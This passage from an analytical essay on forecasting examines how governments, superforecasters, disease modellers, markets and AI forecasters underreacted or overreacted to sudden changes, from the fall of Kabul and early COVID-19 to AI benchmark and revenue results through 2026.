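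Assad's survival for 13 years then encouraged the reverse error, and many people assumed that he would keep his grip on the country. Lynch (2024) notes in *The Arab Uprisings Never Ended* that the world was shocked when rebels took Damascus in December 2024, less than two weeks after starting their offensive.

### Kabul, August 2021

An equally sudden collapse in Afghanistan had already surprised the US government, which had far more information there. American forces had trained and paid the Afghan army for nearly two decades. In April 2021 President Biden announced that US troops would leave by 11 September. The Taliban, the Islamist movement fighting the government, took rural districts through the early summer, captured its first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August.

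The table gives estimates that officials and a diplomat passed to *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and CNN, in that order.

| Date of report | Estimate | Time until Kabul fell |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | The government could collapse as soon as six months after US forces left | 53 days |
| 10 August | Kabul could fall within 90 days, or within a month according to some officials | 5 days |
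| 13 August | The Taliban could isolate Kabul within a week, possibly within 72 hours | 2 days |

The June estimate, which pointed to early 2022, was already a revision of more optimistic ones. Every later revision was also more pessimistic, which is a reason to suspect underreaction. But the estimates are hard to grade because an event that happens after five days still counts as "within 90 days", and none of the reports gave a probability.

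By 10 August the Taliban had taken eight of Afghanistan's 34 provincial capitals in five days. At that rate it would have held all of them by late August, and the rate was increasing. By 13 August it held about half. Even the officials who said "within a month" allowed more time than a constant rate implied, so they must have expected resistance to stiffen around Kabul.

That was plausible, since the government could have pulled its best troops back to defend the capital. But Kuran's model applies to soldiers too. Soldiers have less reason to fight when they expect the rest of the army to give up, so hearing that the next garrison has surrendered gives them a reason to go home. In a collapse of this kind, the number of surrenders in the past few days is better evidence than the number of troops on paper.

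About two dozen US embassy staff in Kabul were more pessimistic. On 13 July they sent a confidential cable warning that the city could fall soon after 31 August, by then the deadline for US withdrawal. Their warning was much closer than the June estimate but still too optimistic. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, said on 18 August that he had seen nothing that indicated a collapse in 11 days.

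Part of the delay in the table comes from how the estimates became public. Intelligence staff need time to write an assessment and officials need time to leak it, so a report on 10 August may have described the situation several days earlier. When half the provincial capitals fall in a week, an estimate can be out of date before anyone reads it. As in Tunisia, the exact day of the collapse also depended on one man's decision. President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August, and the remaining defence dissolved within hours.

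### What officials said and what they believed

Clinton's remark that Egypt's government was stable, now a standard example of a bad forecast, may have been an attempt to avoid weakening an ally rather than a forecast. Brookings' *What Secretary Clinton Does Not Recognize About Egypt's Anti-Regime Protests* called the statement "flimsy", but a secretary of state who publicly doubts an ally's survival may help bring that ally down, and other allies would notice. Seyom Brown, a political scientist who had worked in the State Department, explained in SMU's *Clinton stays on message as Egypt evolves* that public pressure on Mubarak would have damaged relations with Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

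American officials seem to have been more worried in private. According to *The New Yorker*, Obama ordered a review of political reform in the region in August 2010, citing growing discontent. On 13 January 2011, 12 days before calling Egypt stable, Clinton warned Arab leaders in Qatar that the region's foundations were "sinking into the sand". A senior CIA official told the Senate in February that the agency had warned of instability in Egypt late the previous year, without knowing what might trigger it. That claim was fairly safe to make in hindsight, and a general warning of instability is much weaker than a forecast that Mubarak would fall.

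Once the protests had grown, State Department staff wrote an answer for officials to give if asked whether Egypt was stable. In the version the U.S. State Department (2015) later released, the answer was that the situation was "very volatile" and that Egypt would be more stable if it pursued political reform. Officials could speak more freely about Tunisia, where the ruler had already gone. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Evolving U.S. Reaction to the Protests in Tunisia and Egypt* reports that a senior American diplomat in Tunis offered help with elections on 26 January, one day after Clinton's remark about Egypt.

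Afghanistan provides direct evidence of the gap. On 8 July 2021 Biden said publicly that the Taliban were highly unlikely to overrun the whole country. On 23 July, in a phone call that Reuters later obtained, he told Ghani that there was a need to project a different picture of the war, "whether it is true or not". After the collapse, Biden said that the Afghan government had discouraged a mass evacuation because it feared a crisis of confidence. If soldiers fight only while they expect others to fight, that fear was reasonable, and an honest public forecast could have hastened the collapse.

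In Syria, American and Israeli officials had the opposite incentive. They wanted Assad gone, and telling Syrian officers that the regime was doomed might persuade some of them to defect. Their forecasts of a quick fall are therefore weak evidence of what they privately expected.

An outside forecaster should give such statements a likelihood ratio close to 1, because officials would make them whether or not they were true. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is more informative. Clinton's refusal on 30 January to repeat her claim that Egypt was stable was better evidence than the claim itself, because dropping it risked offending Mubarak and other allies.

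Diplomacy can't explain all of the delay, though. Officials wrote the assessments behind the leaked Kabul estimates for one another and had no need to reassure Afghan soldiers in them, but in the final week they were still revising the estimates more slowly than the Taliban were advancing.

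## The first weeks of COVID-19

Forecasters who followed the coronavirus outbreak in early 2020 had a regular measurement, which nobody had in Cairo or Kabul. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a running total of confirmed cases every day, so forecasters soon found out how wrong they had been. But tests were scarce and the total left out undiagnosed infections, so forecasters had to predict the spread of testing as well as the spread of the virus.

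The table sets dated forecasts beside the main events. The superforecasters worked for Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the team that won the IARPA tournament. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) published their March forecasts at the time. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) analysed weekly surveys of disease modellers. The Washington Post's *How bad will the coronavirus outbreak get in the U.S.?* (2020) reported the experts' projections of 3 March.

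| Date in 2020 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Confirmation that the virus spreads between people | – |
| 27 January | WHO total is 2,798 | – |
| Early February | WHO has declared an international emergency (30 January) | Superforecasters expect 100,000–200,000 cases by 20 March |
| 3 March | – | Experts expect a pandemic, possibly on the scale of the 1957 influenza |
| Early March | – | Superforecasters are up to 96% sure of 100,000–200,000 cases |
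| 13 March | WHO has declared a pandemic (11 March); its total on 12 March is 125,288 | Superforecasters give 86% to 100,000–200,000 cases and 13% to more |
| 16–17 March | Fewer than 100 people have died in the US | Disease modellers give a 46% chance of more than 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year |
| 19 March | WHO total passes 200,000 | – |

### The superforecasters and the March case count

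On 28 January, Good Judgment Open, the company's public website, posted the question *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). Forecasters were given five ranges for the WHO total on 20 March, and the highest, "more than 200,000", turned out to be correct.

*'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) counts the superforecasters' early-February forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 cases as a success, because the total passed 200,000 only one day before the deadline. The forecast was good for its date, since even the bottom of that range was about 36 times the total when the question opened.

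Their March forecasts were much worse. A week before the deadline, they gave 86% to the wrong range and 13% to the right one. This earned a Brier score of about 1.5. The score is the sum of the squared errors on all the possible answers, and the worst possible is 2. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the five ranges 20% would have scored 0.8.

The 13% looks too low even without hindsight. The total had risen by about 7,000 in the past day and 5,000 the day before. Eurasia Group calculated that at this rate it would reach about 190,000 by 20 March, which assumes roughly the same number of new cases each day. But 7,000 was a rise of 5.9%, and growth at that percentage every day would have produced 198,000. The percentage was also up from 4.4% the day before. Eurasia Group noted that further spread and expanded testing could easily push the total past 200,000. A forecaster who expected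 either should have thought a total above 200,000 more likely than not.

The superforecasters were also slow to expect economic damage, though that was harder to foresee. In early February they gave a 78% chance that the euro area would avoid a quarter of falling output in 2020. By 6 March they had lowered this to 51%, Eurasia Group reported. Output fell in the next two quarters reported, but lockdowns caused most of the fall, and Italy had not yet imposed a national lockdown on 6 March.

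### Easy questions and hard ones

Forecasters did very well on some early questions, mostly because little could change before the outcome was known. Tamay (2020), in *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the worldwide count for 17 February. They predicted 75,500 cases and the count was 71,810, but the question stayed open until the day before.

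Users of Good Judgment Open ended up 100% sure that COVID-19 deaths would pass those from the 2003 SARS outbreak before 15 February, which happened on 9 February. They also gave a 95% probability to the correct answer, between 5 and 11, when asked how many US states would have reported cases by 28 February. That number stayed small partly because American laboratories were testing so few people, so a forecaster could get it right while badly underestimating the epidemic.

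Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) describes the superforecasters as exceptionally accurate on nine questions about when sport, entertainment, travel and education would reopen. Everybody knew there was a pandemic by the time those questions arose, so the result is evidence of skill in forecasting how institutions would respond. It also comes from the company that sells the forecasts. The result doesn't contradict the superforecasters' poor result on the March case count.

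Long-range questions were much harder. Metaculus opened its first question about total infections on 19 January, the day before human-to-human transmission was confirmed. On 27 January it opened another, *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), which accepted answers up to 1 billion infections by the end of the year. When it closed on 28 March, the median forecast was 331 million. The outcome was above 1 billion, at least three times the median, but forecasters had given that outcome a 29% chance.

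### Weekly surveys of disease modellers

McAndrew and Reich surveyed researchers who model infectious disease weekly for 13 weeks from 18 February. They invited 72 people, of whom 41 took part at least once and 15 to 22 answered each week. McAndrew writes in *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19* that one question in the first survey was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April. The country had about 139,000 by 29 March.

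Each Monday or Tuesday the modellers also predicted how many confirmed US cases there would be by Sunday. McAndrew and Reich averaged their probabilities with equal weight to produce a combined forecast. In the first four surveys, the median of this forecast was on average 51% too low. In the other nine it was off by 2.5% on average.

Yet all 13 of the combined 90% intervals contained the reported number. This can happen when a few modellers expect a much higher number than the rest. Suppose 20 modellers each give a narrow range and the true number turns out to be 2,000. Eighteen of the ranges lie below 2,000, mostly around 1,000, and two lie above it. The combined median is about 1,000, which is 50% too low. But a tenth of the combined probability is above 2,000, and a 90% interval leaves out only the top and bottom 5%, so it includes 2,000 even though all 20 ranges missed it.

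In the first five surveys, the typical modeller did worse than McAndrew and Reich's "unskilled forecaster", which spreads probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers that any modeller proposed. Most modellers were individually too sure, but the combined interval contained the actual number because they disagreed with one another.

McAndrew and Reich suggest that the combined 90% intervals may have been too wide, since all 13 contained the true value. But 13 independent, perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would all do so about a quarter of the time. Narrower intervals from the same surveys did miss. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) point out that the fifth survey, on 16–17 March, gave an 80% interval of 7,061 to 24,180 cases for the following Sunday, and the count was 33,404. The median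 forecast was below the top of that interval, so it was more than 27% too low. The 2.5% average error for the later surveys must therefore include errors in opposite directions that partly cancelled out.

The same modellers did much worse when forecasting two weeks ahead. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert* reports that their average estimate for 29 March was about 20,000 cases, a total the country had already passed a week earlier. The actual number was 123,000 to 139,000, depending on the source, and only 3 of the 18 modellers gave a range that included it. The accompanying discussion noted that errors of this kind tend to be correlated. The 15 misses are closer to one shared mistake than to 15 separate ones, because the modellers were all looking at the same counts and could easily have made the same wrong assumption about testing.

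The modellers probably improved partly because McAndrew and Reich began sending them weekly feedback on 9 March. The task also became easier because growth slowed. Confirmed US cases quadrupled between 22 and 29 March, then took another three weeks to grow about fivefold. When growth is that much slower, the same mistake about the growth rate causes a much smaller error in a week-ahead forecast.

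### Too few tests

Forecasts of confirmed cases could have been 50% too low even if forecasters didn't underestimate the spread of the virus. If infections triple in a week while laboratories double the share of infections they detect, confirmed new cases rise sixfold. A forecaster who correctly expects infections to triple but assumes the detected share stays the same will predict half the actual number of new cases.

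Changes in the definition of a case caused similar problems. On 12 February the Chinese province of Hubei began counting patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, such as by lung scan. Its daily case count jumped almost tenfold as a result, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Daily News Brief* (2020) reported. A few days earlier, experts had told Reuters (*Peak coronavirus?*, 2020) that the data had too many gaps for anyone to predict reliably when the outbreak would peak.

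A forecast can also look like a false alarm when its estimate of infections is compared with confirmed cases. In late January, researchers at Lancaster Medical School in England estimated that Wuhan could have more than 190,000 cases within two weeks (UW Global Health described the estimate at the time). Three weeks later, only about 72,000 cases had been confirmed worldwide. The Lancaster estimate may have been too high, but the confirmed count can't establish that, because many infected people were never tested.

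Nobody knew how many infections the tests were missing. In seven surveys from 2 March to 27 April, the modellers' median estimates of the share of US infections that tests had detected ranged from 6% to 16%. Researchers who fitted models a year later estimated that the share in early March might have been as low as 0.1%, though these estimates were also very uncertain. If 100 people have tested positive, a detection rate of 10% implies 1,000 infections and a rate of 0.1% implies 100,000. If cases double every three or four days, infections take about three weeks to grow from 1,000 to 100,000.

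Forecasters can be excused for not knowing the true number of infections when tests were scarce, but not for taking low counts as good news. Suppose a country has an outbreak but tests so few people that it has only a 10% chance of discovering it in a given week. A week without a discovery is then 90% likely if there is an outbreak and certain if there isn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which is very weak evidence against an outbreak. With enough testing to have a 90% chance of discovery, the ratio would be 0.1, and a week without a discovery would be very reassuring.

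Many people seem to have shown system neglect by treating the first situation like the second. Shannon Gifford, a superforecaster who worked for the mayor of Denver, told Law that colleagues responded with blank looks in January to Gifford's warning that the virus could crash the economy. Gifford thought the lack of testing had lulled people into believing there was little to worry about.

Testing can't fully explain the superforecasters' 13% forecast on 13 March either. They were forecasting confirmed cases, the count was up to date, and they knew that countries were expanding testing, so they underreacted to the available evidence.

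### Forecasts of deaths

Forecasts of deaths suggest that the disease modellers had recognised the discontinuity by mid-March. These forecasts depend less on testing than forecasts of infections do, because deaths are harder to miss than mild infections. On 16–17 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the modellers gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. About 337,000 people died. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths.

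The modellers were nevertheless too optimistic on average. In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May, their median predictions ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000 deaths. All five of their intervals contained the outcome, but the intervals were wide, and the first started at 6,000, so this is only weak evidence of accuracy. McAndrew and Reich did not ask about deaths before 16 March, so the surveys cannot establish when the modellers changed their minds.

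In early May the modellers forecast deaths more accurately than Metaculus users, with a median of 256,000 against 197,000. When *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert* first compared the two groups on the same questions about case counts, the modellers also did better, but Metaculus users overtook them as more results came in. One explanation is that amateurs are better at guessing what governments will do. A commenter there objected that a new policy can't affect confirmed cases within a week, because people take days to develop symptoms, get tested and receive results. Week-ahead forecasts depend mainly on how many people are already infected, so the amateurs must have been estimating that better too.

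Tetlock suggested to Law that experts had been good at warning of the fundamental danger, while talented amateurs were better at following how it developed later. The results above are consistent with this, but they cover only a few weeks.

Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, almost all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts included statisticians, doctors and epidemiologists. The figures below are for the UK by the end of 2020, and the outcomes for infections and lethality are estimates.

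| | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |

The public thought the virus was more than three times as deadly as it was and would infect about one twenty-fifth as many people as it did. Anyone who divided reported deaths by confirmed cases would have made both errors, because mild cases missing from the confirmed count make an epidemic look smaller and deadlier than it is.

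Participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. For deaths, the range contained the right answer for 36% of the experts and 10% of the public. Asking for a single best guess first may have narrowed the ranges, but that can't explain why the experts did so much better.

This survey doesn't measure updating, since people answered only once. They also couldn't know in April how governments would handle the following winter. The forecasts in a German survey from mid-March, which Recchia and colleagues cite, are harder to excuse. It asked people how many Germans would die by the end of the year, and the actual death toll passed the median answer 16 days later.

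### Share prices and dividends

Investors noticed the outbreak earlier than the timing of the stock market crash suggests. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) divides the first months into three periods. Between 2 and 17 January, some sophisticated investors appear to have started taking the virus into account. Analysts and managers began paying attention after 20 January. An earlier draft of the paper dates the first discussion of the coronavirus on a US earnings call to 22 January.

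Shares in companies with close ties to China did much worse than others until 21 February. The US market as a whole fell sharply only in the last week of February, and then swung up and down in March. So investors seem to have recognised a serious problem in China within days, but took another month to treat it as one for everyone. The evidence for the first half of January is weaker, because other news about China could have moved the same shares.

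Investors may have thought a pandemic was possible even while the market was calm. If they saw a 5% chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by 30%, prices should have fallen by only 1.5%, which is easy to miss among ordinary movements. At a 50% chance, they should have fallen by 15%. Investors can therefore raise their estimates steadily for weeks before prices fall enough to look like a crash.

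Share prices also fall when investors demand a higher return for taking risks, even if their forecasts haven't changed. In *Coronavirus*, Gormsen and Koijen (2020) therefore used dividend futures, contracts that pay out the dividends of the companies in a share index for a particular year. From these prices they calculated limits on how far expected dividends could have fallen, and used a simple model to estimate expected growth.

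Gormsen and Koijen found that expected growth in Europe and the US began to fall after the lockdown in Italy, and fell further with the travel restrictions that followed. They estimated that by 16 March, investors had lowered their expectations for US growth over the next quarter by 2.5%, at an annual rate. US output fell at an annual rate of about 30% in the second quarter. That looks like a huge underreaction, but the estimate depends on the model that converts dividends into economic growth, and no earlier recession had involved governments closing businesses on that scale.

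The estimates for dividends were much gloomier. By 18 March, the forecast for US dividend growth over a year was down 28%. Gormsen and Koijen noted in VoxEU that long-term expectations had fallen less than in the financial crisis, so investors may have expected a shorter slump.

Around 24 March, news of government spending raised share prices and long-term growth expectations but had little effect on short-term ones. Gormsen and Koijen report that expected dividends improved from 1 April. Investors may have panicked in mid-March, but the recovery alone doesn't prove that they did, because the government's response had changed the outlook.

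### Who pays for close attention?

David Manheim had studied pandemic preparedness for years but was still slow to see how bad COVID-19 would be. In *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem* (2020), he says he was concerned in January but did not suggest until early March that the US should clearly expect large numbers of deaths.

Manheim blames part of the delay on staying too close to the base rate. Most alarming outbreaks turn out to be minor, and a 2014 warning of a million Ebola cases had proved far too high. He is unsure how to avoid the mistake, because staying near the base rate is usually right and following every new outbreak closely takes a lot of effort.

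*Lessons from covid predictions always use multiple models* gives a similar account of a prediction from around January 2020 that the outbreak would probably level off before it went global. The forecaster reasoned that swine flu, SARS, Ebola and Zika had all fizzled out. But swine flu did go global in 2009, though it was much less deadly than people had feared. On that list, the base rate for worldwide spread was at least one in four, even if the base rate for worldwide disaster was zero in four. The forecaster had used the base rate for disaster to predict whether the outbreak would spread.

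Manheim also trusted the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to carry out its pandemic plans, followed epidemiologists' opinions, and assumed that Good Judgment's combined forecast was better than any individual's. That forecast turned out to be "WAY optimistic". If each of these groups was partly relying on the others, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

Manheim may remember what he said in January more favorably than the record supports. One reader followed the link to what he wrote at the time and found mostly a warning that early estimates of fatality rates are too high and that officials should avoid false alarms. The reader would not have taken it as a call for serious concern.

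In the discussion that followed, John Wentworth argued that beating the base rate requires somebody to do the laborious work. A forecaster can do that work, accept the base rate, or find someone else who is already doing it. Finding someone else requires knowing whom to trust, and experts on rare events get so little feedback that their skill is hard to judge. Manheim had tried relying on others and trusted the wrong people.

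Suppose one alarming outbreak in 50 becomes a disaster, and judging each one properly takes a week of full-time work. A forecaster would then spend about a year for each disaster they caught. Hardly anyone would do that for a place on a leaderboard. Manheim estimated that faster information about a pandemic like COVID-19 is worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than a year of a forecaster's work costs. But the benefit goes to everybody, so no single forecaster has enough reason to do the work.

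Manheim proposed large rewards for people who correctly move away from the consensus early, especially on very rare events. Rewarding only correct alarms would encourage people to raise the alarm about everything, so false alarms would need an equally serious penalty. Another participant suggested training forecasters on rare events and using scoring rules that penalize overconfidence more heavily. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a project in which a foundation paid Good Judgment for public forecasts. These were online by the last week of March, too late to help anyone notice that a pandemic had begun.

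Manheim concluded that superforecasting was worse at noticing rare events early than he had hoped. The participant who suggested the new scores thought this went too far, since the evidence was only that most of the part-time superforecasters on one project had been too optimistic. Manheim also thought that members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, had recognised the danger before he did. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* disputes that the forum was ahead of the public, noting that shops in several North American cities had sold out of face masks in January. Masks are cheap, though, so someone might sensibly buy one at a 2% risk.

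### Omicron, when people knew the pattern

By late 2021, forecasters had watched earlier variants replace one another and knew what to measure when a new one appeared. When Omicron emerged that November, Metaculus was already running a forecasting tournament with the Virginia Department of Health. The tournament ran until March 2022, and 129 people made over 8,000 predictions. Metaculus also asked separate questions about Omicron.

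Within a few weeks, forecasters recognised how fast Omicron was spreading. At first they expected it to become the most common variant in the US by the middle of March 2022. By the second half of December 2021, they expected this to happen about three months earlier, which was roughly correct. They also raised their estimate of its growth advantage over the previous variant, Delta, from almost 20% to 30%, still below the eventual figure of 37%.

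In January 2020, nobody had a reliable growth rate to check official estimates against. Forecasters had one for Omicron, which helped many of them avoid overreacting when the CDC estimated on 20 December 2021 that the variant had made up 73% of US infections in the week of 12–18 December. They said the figure was implausible given how fast Omicron was growing, and the CDC later revised it to 22.5%.

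By 6 December forecasters also thought it more likely than not that Omicron was less deadly than Delta. When two papers on 22 December reported a lower risk of hospitalisation, the forecast rose from 67% on the 21st to 80% on the 23rd, roughly doubling the odds.

But they repeated the old mistake with case numbers. In December, their forecasts for four and eight weeks ahead rose quickly but stayed close to the latest count instead of projecting its growth forward. The forecasts were mostly too low while cases were rising and too high once cases were falling. The tournament made this worse by capping the answers people could give, and some of the caps turned out to be too low.

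Computer models had the same trouble. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 24 teams' 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. The Metaculus forecasts of Virginia's cases were about as accurate as a combination of such models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two other comparisons of people and models during COVID-19, in which people tended to beat the models on cases but did worse than the combined models on deaths. That may be because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can use.

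Knowing the pattern therefore helped forecasters identify the change much more than predict its size. It also didn't always help them spot the next change. In the last round of the tournament, they expected cases to keep falling and did not foresee the wave from Omicron's successor, BA.2. Their forecast for the date of the next peak was 84 days too early, the largest error the question allowed.

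## AI results that came sooner than forecast, 2022 to 2026

People who forecast AI progress usually get data sooner than epidemiologists did in March 2020. AI companies tend to publish a new model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on the day they announce the model. Many forecasters still expected slower progress than occurred.

### Four results from the 2022 tournament

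The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022. It ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to results AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
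| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. These figures greatly exaggerate how wrong both groups were, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four.

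The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

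These are single forecasts from 2022, so they measure surprise and not slow updating.

### An open problem expected in 2054

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve a famous unsolved math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and cites this as one of the clearest misses.

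Other forecasts seem much less wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel's figure for 2030 was 20%, according to Aigazine. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

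But these forecasts were closer to one another than they look. If AI has the same chance of solving such a problem each year until it succeeds, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. The panel's 20% by 2030 also implies about 4%, and Todd's 7% implies about 3%. Most forecasters presumably thought success was less likely in the early years than later, so their probabilities for September 2026 were probably even lower.

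Todd gives two reasons why his own forecast was wrong. He did not expect AI to improve so fast on difficult problems with known answers, and he expected a larger gap between solving them and having original insights. The second reason is a mistaken assumption about how abilities are related that better updating on benchmark scores would not have fixed.

### Before and after o3

Forecasts made before and after a sudden result are better evidence of how forecasters update. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model. It scored about 24% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The previous best score was 2%. The model also scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test on which AI had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. Willison (2024) reported the same day that François Chollet, a co-founder of the organisation behind ARC-AGI, had written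 that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, was running a forecasting survey when o3 was announced. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question asked for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. The median forecast submitted before the announcement was lower than the score o3 achieved, a year ahead of the deadline. Forecasts submitted afterwards were much higher, but they came from different people, so the survey doesn't show how much any one person's forecast changed.

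On other questions, forecasters expected too much progress. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast in February 2025 was 65.7%. That month, traders in a small Manifold market with the same title put the chance of a score above 50% at 59%. The best score turned out to be 40.7%. By late October, traders in a larger Manifold market on the same question were leaning too low, giving a 57% chance to a score below 35% and only 9% to the range that included the final result.

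Forecasts were too low, then too high, then too low again within a year. Some of this error was reasonable. Nobody knew in January whether another jump would follow, or exactly how good o3 was. The survey only counted results that cost no more than paying a person to do equally well, and OpenAI had not said what o3's score cost. In a discussion on Manifold, the organisers first estimated that o3 would count as 16% under that rule, then raised this to 24%. Only 15 people had forecast on Metaculus by February, and 14 had traded in the small market. A fall from 59% to about 10% in the probability of a score above 50% is also well within what Augenblick and Rabin's test allows for a rational forecaster. Forecasts had risen sharply within weeks of o3, so the response to it was not slow.

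### Good forecasts of benchmarks, poor ones of revenue

The AI Digest survey also allows a broader test of one-year-ahead forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the survey's median answers with what happened.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
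| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These respondents were unusually bullish. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their benchmark forecasts were roughly right, although the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, since it combines low forecasts made before o3 with higher ones made afterwards.

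Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, made her forecasts a week before o3. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low.

The revenue figures are annualised (one month's revenue multiplied by 12). Part of the miss came from old data. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on August 2024 data for OpenAI, and Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from Epoch AI's figure would have given about $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap. The rest was forecasting error, because revenue grew about 4.8 times rather than 3.4.

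Old data also explains some of the error on Cybench. The survey listed the best score for respondents as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%.

At least one revenue forecast for 2025 was close. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that the project's scenario, published in April 2025, put OpenAI's revenue at $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. But forecasts for the next year were again too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

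In 2025, this bullish group was about right on benchmarks and overestimated public concern, so Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too broad for that year. Todd acknowledges that most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

### Asking the same experts twice

The expert panel has repeated one of its questions, so changes in individual panelists' answers can be tracked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

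Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. After nine months of the same public news, 15% of participants had raised their rating by more than a point and 11% had lowered theirs by more than a point. Nobody can yet say who moved in the right direction, because the question is about 2040.

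Within three weeks of the survey's opening, AI time horizons had nearly reached the median forecasts for the end of 2026. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an independent evaluator, measures it on software tasks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

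Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos when the survey opened, so panelists could have known that a stronger model was coming. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) forecast its time horizon on 7 April, before METR had tested the model, by comparing earlier models' general capability scores with their time horizons. The comparison suggested that Mythos would have a horizon of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate, up from 12 for the previous leader, and this estimate proved about right.

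Even Donahue's method would not have predicted the 80% result, because raising 1.5 hours by the same third gives only 2 hours. The panelists can fairly say that the jump was hard to foresee, but their forecasts for later years are harder to defend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert put that milestone in 2030 and superforecasters put it in 2028. The experts must either have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or not have checked one answer against the other.

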